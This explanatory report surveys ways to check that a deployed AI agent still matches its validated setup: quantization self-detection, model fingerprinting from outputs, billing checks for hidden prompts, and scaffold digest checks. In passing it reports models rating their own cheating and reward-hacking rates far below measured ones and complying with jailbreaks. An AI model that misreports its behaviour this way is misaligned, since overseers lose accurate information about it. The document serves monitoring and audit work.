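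The researchers had trained the adapter on copies made with GPTQ in groups of 128 weights, and it failed on copies made with AWQ or round-to-nearest. The 8-bit copies all answered "16-bit". Accuracy dropped steeply even when only GPTQ's group size changed, to 64 or 256, and training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not solve the problem. Izawa and colleagues conclude that each method leaves its own fingerprint and that the adapter had learned to match fingerprints to labels. This is the worst way for a check against the envelope to fail, because if someone swapped in an 8-bit copy made by an unfamiliar method, the model would report the 16-bit precision that the company had recorded, and the check would pass.

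### A token that rounds differently in each format

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, built a clear trace into the model instead of training it to read the traces rounding happens to leave. They modified Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B and ran them in llama.cpp, a common program for running models on ordinary computers, in nine number formats, from 32-bit to 2-bit. The unmodified Qwen3 picked the right format from a list of nine in 11.5% of trials, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When it could answer freely, it denied having a precision.

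The hardest formats to tell apart are fp32, fp16 and bf16. The developers released both models in bf16, so the weights have practically the same values in all three formats and only the arithmetic differs. A probe on the unmodified Qwen3 separated these three only 60% of the time at the first layer and no better than chance by the middle of the network.

Dai and Fan's mechanism has three parts, which they call the organ, the nerve and the cortex. The organ is an otherwise unused token that the conversation template places near the start of each conversation. Like every token, it has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the network's input. Dai and Fan chose these numbers so that each number format distorts them differently. For example, a value equal to one third of the largest in its block survives 4-bit rounding but shifts by 8.3% of that largest value under 3-bit rounding.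 A value equal to one quarter survives 3-bit rounding but shifts by 1.4% under 4-bit rounding. The pattern of shifts across the whole list identifies the format.

The nerve is an attention head added at layer 3. From every later position in the conversation, it attends almost entirely to the special token. It converts the barcode into one of nine codes and writes that code into directions of the residual stream that ordinary text hardly uses. Dai and Fan designed both parts by hand.

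Dai and Fan trained only the cortex, 256 extra neurons in each of layers 4 to 27 that turn the code into an answer. In half of the later training examples, the model ran in one format but received the code of another, and the correct answer was the code's format. Without this step, the neurons learned to rely on incidental traces of rounding. These traces differed between the training simulator and the real program, where the model misnamed three of the nine formats. Training the neurons alone, without the organ and the nerve, gave only 61% accuracy because the model could not distinguish the four finest formats.

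With all three parts in place, Qwen3 named its format correctly in 99.9% of 3,128 trials and Llama in 98.9%. The trials used 72 questions that had not appeared in training, in six languages. Some questions came after a long document or under an unfamiliar system prompt. Scores on a mathematics test did not change significantly, but the additions changed the first token of the reply to about a fifth of ordinary prompts. Most of these changes were stylistic.

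Dai and Fan also tested whether the answers come from this mechanism. When they cancelled the nerve's code but left every token in place, Qwen3's score fell from 216 correct answers out of 216 to 71, and Llama's to 58. When they replaced the code with that of another format, the model named the substituted format in 86–87% of trials, excluding the 2-bit format, which no other format's code could override. These results are much stronger evidence that the answers depend on the code than accuracy alone would be.

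All of this took place on one *backend*, the part of llama.cpp that does the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. On other backends, the same models were right in only 44–78% of trials. The table gives these results and how often a simple classifier could identify the format from the nerve's code, using reference codes measured on the same backend.

| Backend | Qwen3's own answer | Llama's own answer | Classifier on Qwen3's code | Classifier on Llama's code |
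|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM processor (used in training) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| x86 processor | 76% | 76% | 99% | 90% |
| CUDA (Nvidia graphics chips) | 57% | 78% | 98% | 89% |
| Metal (Apple graphics chips) | 44% | 54% | 89% | 89% |

Even on the ARM processor, a model can misidentify files that mix formats. Q4_K_M, a popular download format, keeps some parts of the model at higher precision than others. One version of the modified Qwen3 labeled it bf16, while a second version, trained by the same recipe, mostly labeled it as its main 4-bit format. If the payments company had relied on the first version, it would have mistaken this 4-bit file for the March precision. The models also gave familiar names to formats outside the nine. For instance, both versions of Llama labeled a simple 4-bit format fp32 on every question.

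### The argument that the model should be the "source of truth"

Dai and Fan draw a broader conclusion, that the model should be "the source of truth about its own condition". They prefer this to a label, which gives only the declared setting and can be corrupted by a bug in any component that passes it along. They also prefer it to a monitor outside the model, which they argue has to infer the model's state from its outputs. They argue that a sense inside the model reads that state directly, in the arithmetic that may have degraded, and reports it in the same channel as the answer.

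They are right about labels, as their own tests show. On Metal, llama.cpp multiplies the numbers in a file labelled fp32 in half precision. Anthropic's servers had the same kind of mismatch when the compiler ran some operations in 32 bits and others in 16. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two widely used serving programs for faults that degraded the output without any error message. About 19% of these faults came from numerical precision alone, not from a mistake in the program's logic.

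But the model's answer is one of nine labels it learned in training. Metal's arithmetic matches none of them, and the model still outputs one. In Anthropic's case, no single label would have been correct. Most of the faults that Gu and colleagues studied had causes other than precision. In one, a configuration error restricted Gemma 3 to nearby text in every layer instead of five out of six. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark dropped by nearly 30%. Developers needed three months to find the cause, and a correct report of the number format would not have helped them.

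An outsider who has a trusted copy of the model can check its replies against that copy, whereas someone who sees only a few replies has to infer the model's state from them, as Izawa and colleagues' results on text confirm. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave a verifier such a copy and the random seed that the provider used to choose its tokens. The verifier runs the provider's reply through its copy and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match, and the rest differ only because of rounding noise. The verifier scores each mismatch by how strongly its copy preferred a different token, then averages the scores. This detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. When the provider also sent compressed activations, 2 tokens were enough.

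An outside tool can also inspect the computation. Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, matches the parts of a faulty serving program with those of a trusted one and compares their activations. It divides each part's error by the error that low precision alone causes in the trusted program, so a value near 1 indicates ordinary rounding. Faulty parts scored between 3.1 and 1,093. On 17 real faults, Ekka's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time. However, it needs a trusted program for comparison, and it diagnoses a known problem rather than watching for new ones.

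The modified model also relies on inference, because it works out the format of billions of weights from how one token's embedding came through the first few layers. Dai and Fan tested this link by storing the embedding in one format and the rest of the model in another. The answers then matched the format of the rest of the model or some third format, and in Qwen3 they usually changed when the researchers repeated the training.

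The sense can itself fail silently, although the argument's main appeal is that it would turn silent failures into reported ones. After Dai and Fan cancelled the nerve's code, the models still replied in the usual form, "Precision: …", but named the wrong format. Leaving the special token out of the conversation template had a similar effect, reducing Qwen3's score from 216 to 31. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the sense is working. Dai and Fan acknowledge this and suggest that a deployed version should be able to answer that it is unsure.

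The model also lacks information about how much its format reduces its accuracy, and the format's name is a poor guide. In Izawa and colleagues' tests, the 16-bit Qwen3-32B scored 69.1 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. "4-bit" would be a correct report for all its 4-bit copies, but the GPTQ copy lost 1.3 points, the AWQ copy 2.5 and the round-to-nearest copy 43.3. For Gemma 3, an 8-bit copy made with AWQ lost 18.8 points, while a 4-bit copy made with GPTQ lost only 2.8.

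Safety behaviour is also hard to predict from the format. The default 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, but Kaya's AWQ copy, which also stores 4.5 bits per weight, complied about as often as the original. Kaya also built copies with errors of the same size as the real rounding errors, either by shuffling the real errors within each group of weights or by substituting random noise. On average, these copies showed almost no shift. The shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, which the format's name does not specify.

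None of this matters for the precision row, because any format other than bf16 fails the check, whatever its effect on the model. But it matters for the larger role Dai and Fan have in mind, in which the model would lower its confidence, warn its user or request higher precision. They leave that step to later work.

### The same signal read by another component

Both studies found a signal inside the model that another component could read without prompting the model for an answer, just as Ferrara's probes recovered alterations that the models did not report. We can therefore compare two components that could use the same signal to do the check: the model, which turns it into an answer, and a separate program that receives a copy of the activations.

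Accuracy depends little on whether the classifier or the model does the check, provided the model has learned the reference codes for the hardware it runs on. On CUDA, the classifier in the table identifies Qwen3's format 98% of the time using reference codes from CUDA. The model's own answers on CUDA were right 57% of the time when it had learned only the ARM processor's codes, and 97% of the time after Dai and Fan retrained one Qwen3 on both sets.

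Retraining takes the model outside the March envelope, though, while recalibrating an external classifier only requires measuring nine new reference codes and saving them in a file. An external classifier also gives the model no information about its precision, so the model has one less cue it could use to behave differently under test.

The more important difference is who can falsify the result. The model's report is text, so it depends on the prompt and on every component that handles the reply. Someone who controls the conversation template can remove the special token, and someone who controls the scaffold can edit the answer. Dai and Fan's models mostly kept to the right format under system prompts that set a persona or a language, but these prompts did not ask for a false report. A model trained to follow instructions would probably obey a prompt that told it to always answer "bf16".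 An outside classifier's result does not pass through any of these steps.

However, using a classifier outside the model to read the signal protects only the step from the signal to the verdict. The classifier is just as exposed as the model to tampering with the signal itself. Dai and Fan changed the models' answers by substituting another format's code, and a classifier that read the same code would also have given the wrong answer.

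The two checks also require the company to trust different parties. If it relies on the model's answer, it trusts the training behind that answer, the instructions in the prompt and the scaffold. If it relies on a classifier, it trusts whoever runs the serving stack to supply genuine activations, and that is often the provider whose work it wants to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could produce the text by some other means, then run it through the correct model and send the activations from that second run. The activations would match even though the correct model had not written the reply. Their token-based method detects this by also checking how the provider chose each token.

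Neither the adapter nor a probe can reliably identify a format that was left out of calibration. Izawa and colleagues tested only the adapter on unfamiliar methods, but they attribute its failure to each method leaving a different fingerprint, which would also affect a probe trained on the same examples. Any classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will label an unfamiliar format as one of the formats on that list.

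Izawa and colleagues suggest storing one fingerprint of the unquantized model and reporting any departure from it. This suits the precision row, which permits a single value, so the check does not have to identify what replaced it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests an outside verifier of this kind. The verifier is calibrated only on the 16-bit model and flags summaries of the model's computation that deviate from that reference. It reliably detected 8-bit and 4-bit copies for three of four models. For the smallest, Qwen-1.5B, it caught the 8-bit copy in 11% of cases on mathematics and 4% on code, with false alarms held to 1%.

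Setting the threshold is the difficult part, because harmless differences between chips also change the measurements. Karvonen and colleagues found that accepting two types of graphics chip as normal for one Qwen model made the smallest deviation they tested, a slight increase in the randomness of token choice, harder to detect.

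## Does a model know itself better than an outside observer does?

Two other rows of the payments company's table seem easier to check by asking the model. For the cheating rate, someone could ask the agent how often it would cheat. For the weights row, which concerns which model is running, someone could ask the model its name. An outside observer can try to answer both questions from the model's replies. A fair comparison gives the model and the observer the same information, because a model that has seen its own test record may beat an observer who hasn't, regardless of how well it knows itself.

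### Predicting how a model will behave

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests self-knowledge by having a model predict its own behaviour. It uses nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure or breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists, and divides each evaluation into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers a question, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. For every condition, the model predicts how often it will show the behaviour. Its score is the correlation *r* between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and about 0 for an uninformative one.

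The study tested twelve model entries: six small to mid-size models, and three frontier models that each ran with and without reasoning. The table gives average correlations with the target model's measured behaviour.

| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models about themselves) |
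| The model's record in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models about themselves) |

When the models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the researchers asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. The middle row is the most direct comparison because the analyst, another model (Claude Sonnet 4), read the same record as the model under test. The analyst's predictions were better. The models also predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record.

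A result like this means little if all models behave alike, because there is then nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model:

**model-specific share = 1 − (*r*ₚ / *c*)²**

Here *r*ₚ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r*ₚ is 0.90 and *c* is 0.95, the share is about 0.10, which is roughly its value for the reward hacking evaluation. In that evaluation, the one closest to the company's cheating row, an exam awards the most points to an answer the model believes is wrong. The models mostly choose that answer on the same subjects, so the evaluation provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

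The share was about 0.97 on the airline evaluation, where a self-aware model had the most room to do well. When the models could see the opening of each task, their predictions about themselves scored only +0.11, compared with −0.09 for their predictions about agents in general. However, there were only seven test conditions, and the opening reveals little about a long conversation.

Correlation measures whether a model ranks the conditions correctly, but the company's row sets a limit on a rate, so the level of the estimate matters too. The models rated themselves more favorably than AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher,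 so they were not simply giving lower numbers when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

Direct self-reports were on average 19 percentage points lower than the rates measured from actual behaviour. The company's limit is 4%, so with an error of that size, an agent that cheated on 20% of its tasks would report about 1% and pass.

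Asking about AI agents in general removes much of the bias, but it can't serve as the check either. The cheating row is meant to show whether this particular agent has changed since March, and a description of AI agents in general would be the same before and after such a change.

Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, although the uncertainty is wide enough that a modest improvement is possible. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the trained models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

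### Where models do predict themselves better

Other experiments have found that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test. It trains one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trains a second model on the same data to predict the first model's answers. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does, it must have information about itself that the training data did not supply. The paper's fine-tuned models had this advantage.

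*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage could also arise without introspection, because two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so it may predict itself well for the same reason that it predicts a close relative well. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. In Lindsey's view, the results do not show that a model is aware of how it processes anything.

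Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without any special training. They gave models four tasks and allowed no visible reasoning:

- predict a given word, from the first to the tenth, of the reply the model would write;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning;
- work out which of five versions of a question had produced one of its replies;
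- guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

Averaged over the tasks, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). The dilemma task has a good control, which compares GPT-5.2's instant answer to a dilemma with its instant prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The prediction was closer to the model's eventual choices, so it wasn't merely the instant answer restated.

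*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also supports the view that a model knows itself better than an outside observer does. In its experiments, models predicted another model's behaviour using that model's explanations of itself. These explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when the outside explainer was stronger. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, showed it too.

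Two further studies found no such benefit. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to judge claims about how they would behave. With the same training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

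Part of the disagreement comes from what the models had to predict. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about one reply or one decision, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network may already represent a feature of its next reply while it processes the prompt, so the model can use that representation when it predicts the reply. But no single run of the network represents how often it would cheat across hundreds of tasks. This is an interpretation, but it fits both sets of results.

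The outsiders also had different information. In Naphade and colleagues' experiment, the other models made their predictions without any training on the target's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's analyst had a record to read, as the payments company would. The company needs a rate and has the results from March, so its situation is much closer to Blandfort and Pawar's, where the outsider did better. A good prediction of a single reply would add little, because the scaffold can inspect the reply once it arrives.

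### Asking a model what it is

Models often misidentify themselves. Of 41 models in *Just Ask* (2026), 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for instance by having them complete the label for a museum exhibit about themselves. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The models most often claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

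Newer versions can be much better. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain designed the prompts to cause mistakes, so these figures do not measure how often models misname themselves in ordinary use. The figures are also approximate, because a language model gave every final verdict. When the researchers checked some verdicts by hand, they found that it had not consistently separated direct claims from hedged ones.

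A line in the prompt can determine which model an AI system says it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no system prompt, which version of Claude they were. Both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model with a stable identity would have corrected the premise.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o a list of pronouns and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Claude" after each. When the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, 98.9% of its choices linked "GPT" with words such as "me" and "Claude" with words such as "they", compared with 0.1% when the prompt identified it as Claude. Gemini also followed a prompt that called it Claude, but only partly followed one that called it GPT.

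The name a model gives for itself can come from training data, the developer's instructions or the system prompt, so it is closer to a declared setting than to a measurement. Even a correct name is not specific enough for the weights row, because a fine-tuned or 4-bit copy would normally give the same name as the original.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

An outside observer can look at a model's habits rather than what it calls itself. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent each of 96 requests, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only.", to 94 models eight times. Models agree on many answers, but each has unusual ones that it repeats. A model's profile records how often it gave each answer to each request.

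To identify an unknown model, Parikh calculates how likely each profiled model would be to give the answers received. For model *m*, the score is a sum over the questions *c* and the answers *a*:

**score(*m*) = Σ log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ]**

Here *n* is the number of times the model gave that answer in its profile, and *N* is the number of answers in the profile for that question. *V* is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The method picks the highest score.

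Suppose there are two models, A and B, with eight profile answers per question and two possible answers to each, so *N* is 8 and *V* is 3. The unknown model answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) and "sparrow". The counts below are invented.

| Answer | A's count | B's count | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell: "petrichor" | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6.1 / 8.3 = 0.735 | 0.1 / 8.3 = 0.012 |
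| Bird: "sparrow" | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2.1 / 8.3 = 0.253 | 5.1 / 8.3 = 0.614 |
| Both | | | 0.186 | 0.0074 |

Adding the logarithms gives −1.68 for A and −4.91 for B, so the method selects A. The two answers together are about 25 times more likely under A, even though "sparrow" alone is more likely under B. The added 0.1 keeps B's likelihood above zero. Without it, a single answer missing from a short profile would rule out a model.

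With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the exact model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% for random guessing. With all 96 questions, it reached 98.4%, and every remaining error mistook a model for another in its family. It also identified all ten models tested on a second hosting service, where Parikh recorded the guesses before looking at the labels. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a single request. They asked for a list of 294 whole numbers chosen on instinct, and 92.7% of the time a trained classifier identified which of 51 models had written it.

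Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. An endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model. One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4 31B. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidate matches for that endpoint.

In this case the model's self-report was right and the endpoint's Maverick label was wrong. When asked its name, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 in two of three tries, while two other Maverick endpoints named Llama and Meta every time. The billed token counts also matched Gemma. Providers charge by the token, and each model family splits text into tokens differently. For three test messages, this endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as Gemma's providers, whereas Maverick's counts were 15, 40 and 21. The provider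 replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was no longer listed.

The name alone would have been weak evidence, because models often misidentify their developer. It became convincing because Parikh could compare it with the answer profile, the token counts and the other endpoints. The evidence conflicted for an endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its visible reasoning included a line about having been trained by Google, but its replies named DeepSeek and its token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokenizer. Parikh left that case unresolved.

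The other two mismatches may not be substitutions. One endpoint was presented as Kimi K2.5 but answered like the older Kimi K2. Genuine K2.5 endpoints did the same when Parikh switched off their reasoning. The other endpoint was Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2, which answered most like a later Mistral model in two of three runs. It correctly named Mistral as its developer, but this doesn't distinguish the two models because Mistral developed both.

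The method chooses from a fixed list, so it assigns an unfamiliar model to the most similar one on the list. The closest match may also differ from the version the company tested. Parikh compared the answers from each of 96 endpoints with those from other providers of the same model. Answers from 22 endpoints differed by more than chance would explain, but 18 of those endpoints still matched the advertised model. Different reasoning settings explain some of these discrepancies.

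### What tests on outputs can tell apart

The payments company needs to know whether anything has changed since March, which is a different question from which known model its agent most resembles. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. They send the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the endpoint, then count the positions at which pairs of replies contain the same token or character:

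**difference = average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between them**

For example, suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint, but a reply from one matches a reply from the other at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Identical models give a difference near zero, and the test raises an alarm if the value is larger than chance would produce. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models failed the test. Some differed from Meta's published weights about as much as a different model would.

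Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply from the endpoint per prompt. For each prompt, they generate 100 replies from a local copy of the genuine model, score every reply by how predictable its tokens are to that copy, and rank the endpoint's reply among the 100. Over many prompts, these ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the endpoint runs the same model and bunch together at some ranks if it runs a different one.

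The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' figures for how sensitive the two tests are. They varied the share of requests that a dishonest provider sent to the altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate. A test that raised only its permitted 5% of false alarms would score 0.05. Even an excellent test scores below 1, because the average includes cases with few or no altered replies.

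| What the provider changed | Comparison of replies | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy of the model | 0.04–0.16 | 0.05–0.13 |
| 4-bit copy of the model | 0.21–0.63 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Hidden prompt that encourages harmful replies | 0.75–0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

Both tests nearly always miss an 8-bit copy and catch a 4-bit copy only some of the time. Gao and colleagues got better results on quantization, with 250 replies per test instead of 100, but could hardly distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time by comparing replies.

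Swapping in another model is much easier to detect. Gao and colleagues' test caught every swap they tried between model families, and about three quarters of the swaps between close relatives such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

An alarm does not show what changed, and the cause can be trivial. For example, one provider's software left out the space at the start of each reply, and the comparison of replies flagged the provider every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it flagged the provider only about a fifth of the time.

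In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often hidden prompts cause tests to wrongly report a model swap. They added each of three harmless system prompts to five open models without changing the weights: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. In these 15 cases, the comparison of replies reported a different model 10 times and the rank test 8 times. With only the single space added, the comparison of replies was wrong for three of the five models.

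Their own test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which ones it chooses over 1,000 requests. It raised one false alarm in the 15 cases and still told apart all 630 pairs of different models. Changing the system prompt alters a model's wording more easily than its preference between equivalent tools.

Whether an alarm is false depends on which row the company is checking. The weights had not changed, so the alarms were false for the weights row. But the March envelope also records the system prompt, and an added instruction takes the system outside it. A test that ignores the added prompt is therefore better for checking the weights but worse for checking the whole envelope. If the wording test fails and the tool-choice test passes, the company has reason to suspect the prompt or the reply format before the weights. Wang and colleagues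 interpret their results on commercial endpoints similarly, but they could not confirm what those providers were running.

### Finding hidden text on the bill

Providers can add text before the customer's message. The company can't detect this from the digest of its own system prompt, but it often can from the bill, because the provider charges for every input token the model processes. Wang and colleagues compared the token counts reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter with the counts they expected from each model's official template, and 44% of the endpoints deviated.

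Parikh asked a range of models "What is today's date?" with no system prompt. GPT-4o was billed for 12 input tokens and Grok 4.7 for 1,247, a gap too large for differences between tokenizers to explain. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, and from the second request on, 1,152 of its input tokens came from a cache of recently processed text, so the same text preceded each message. Parikh could not see the content of that text. Either the model's developer or OpenRouter, which handled all the requests, might have added it.

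The token count can also show what happens to the added text. The Kimi endpoint charged for 19 more tokens than other providers of the same model, but the surplus fell to 1 when Parikh supplied a system prompt, so that prompt had probably replaced a default one. Asking the model is less reliable. Mistral's endpoint replied that it had no instructions, although it charged for 12 more tokens per message than other providers. The extra tokens might be formatting rather than instructions, but the reply didn't indicate that anything had been added.

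Extra tokens do not necessarily mean that the model has changed. Of the 19 endpoints that charged more than their peers, 15 still matched the model they claimed. A normal bill also does not prove that nothing was added. Five models, including GPT-5.5, knew the correct date although the charge covered little more than the question, so the date must have reached them in unbilled text or by some other route.

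### What the outside observer needs from March

All these comparisons need a reference. For an open model, the company can run the published weights itself. For a closed one, it can save replies from the endpoint during the March tests and compare later replies with them, as Gao and colleagues also propose. It has to save them during the tests because the provider may no longer offer the March version when a question arises.

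Collecting the replies is cheap. Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20, and Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full test of one endpoint at well under a dollar. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every night, would raise about 18 alarms a year on an unchanged system, so the company would need a stricter threshold or a second test before stopping the agent.

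A provider that recognises the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary user requests, and Wang and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. Even then, a pass shows only that the replies resemble the reference. Proof that particular weights are loaded would have to come from the machine itself, for example through a signed report of what it has loaded (attestation).

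## What can the scaffold check, and what does it miss?

The tests described so far are ways to infer a change from the model's replies. The payments company doesn't need to infer changes to the system prompt, the tools or the memory, because the scaffold handles all three and can compare them directly with the March record.

### The check at the start of a session and at each step

When an employee opens a session with a bug report, the scaffold loads the March record and makes the comparisons below. It repeats them before every later call to the model.

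| What the scaffold measures | Reference value | If it does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the system prompt | a44f…2d17 | stop |
| Digest of the tool definitions | digest from March | stop |
| Number and length of the notes | 50 notes, 10,000 tokens | warn |
| Length of the whole prompt | longest prompt in the March tests | warn |
| Model name in the provider's reply | name from March | stop before running the reply's command |
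| Type of task | bug repair in the billing code | ask a person |

The company has to add three entries to its March record for this. The first is the model name, because the company can't hash weights that a provider holds. The second is a digest of the full tool definitions, because a tool can keep its name while its description or inputs change. The third is the length of the longest prompt the evaluators tried, because a long session can exceed it.

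Checking only at the start of a session isn't enough. Since 30 October, customers of OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building agents, have been able to replace the whole tool list mid-session, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Some of the new tools take effect at the next model call.

The finished prompt contains the notes, the bug report and the results so far, so its digest changes at every step and can never match a stored value. The scaffold can instead split the prompt into its parts, hash the fixed part (the system prompt), measure the length of the others and confirm that nothing is left over. For example, a 31,000-character prompt might contain 6,000 characters of system prompt, 9,000 of notes, 2,000 of bug report and 13,400 of results, which leaves 600 that other code has added. Checking only the system prompt's digest would miss this addition, because that digest would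 still match.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends that after a prompt mismatch, the software suspend the agent until someone has reviewed the change. Other mismatches can be handled less strictly. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) assigns each rule to a point in the agent's loop. Software enforces hard limits before or during an action, can measure soft limits over completed actions, and refers some cases to a person while the action can still be undone. If the payments agent exceeds its memory limit, a warning is enough while it is reading files, but the scaffold should hold back any change it is about to submit.

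These comparisons are fast. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares tool calls with stored contracts, which include a fingerprint of each tool's interface description. On a synthetic benchmark, the program detected all 35 unsafe cases, blocking 29 and marking the other 6 for review or with a warning. It blocked none of the 10 safe cases and took 0.18 milliseconds on average. The program only returns a decision, which the software that called it has to act on.

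### Why these entries belong with the scaffold

The model receives the prompt as input, but it cannot reliably compute a digest, and much of the scaffold never appears in the prompt. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the scaffold into eight components, including the permission rules, the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach) and the handling of retries and timeouts. The model may get no information about a permission rule until a command fails.

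A hardware check is limited to files that a machine loads once and keeps for weeks, whereas the scaffold composes a new prompt every few seconds, often on a different machine. Only the scaffold has access to the finished prompt, the permissions and the stored notes together. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that uses this access to detect unreviewed edits to an agent after its approval. The software hashes the agent's definition, which consists of its system prompt, choice of model, tools and configuration.

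This advantage depends on who runs the scaffold. With the Agents API, OpenAI runs much of it for the customer, including compaction, which shortens the history of a long session. The customer therefore no longer assembles the exact text that the model reads and cannot hash that text.

### Names that stay the same while the system changes

For a hosted model, the scaffold's only direct evidence about the weights is the model's name, and providers differ in whether they promise that a name will always refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to one fixed version. The older "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, a name the provider can redirect, and points to the most recent dated version of that model. Google Cloud offers aliases that move to each new stable model automatically. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias "chat-latest"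 in August, October and November 2026.

A model name that looks fixed can also come to refer to a different model. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists eight retired models whose names still work. Requests for the coding model grok-code-fast-1 now go to grok-build-0.1. Requests for grok-4-0709, whose name appears to include a date, go to grok-4.3 with low reasoning effort. If the payments company had validated grok-code-fast-1 in March and compared only the name in its own settings, the check would still have passed in June, even though a different model was answering. Comparing the name in the reply is safer, provided the provider reports which model actually answered.

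Even a fixed model name identifies only part of the system that produces the answer. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's name and weights stay the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they encoded images, without changing their names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A customer who had tested image tasks before the fix would have recorded the faulty system's behaviour as the reference value.

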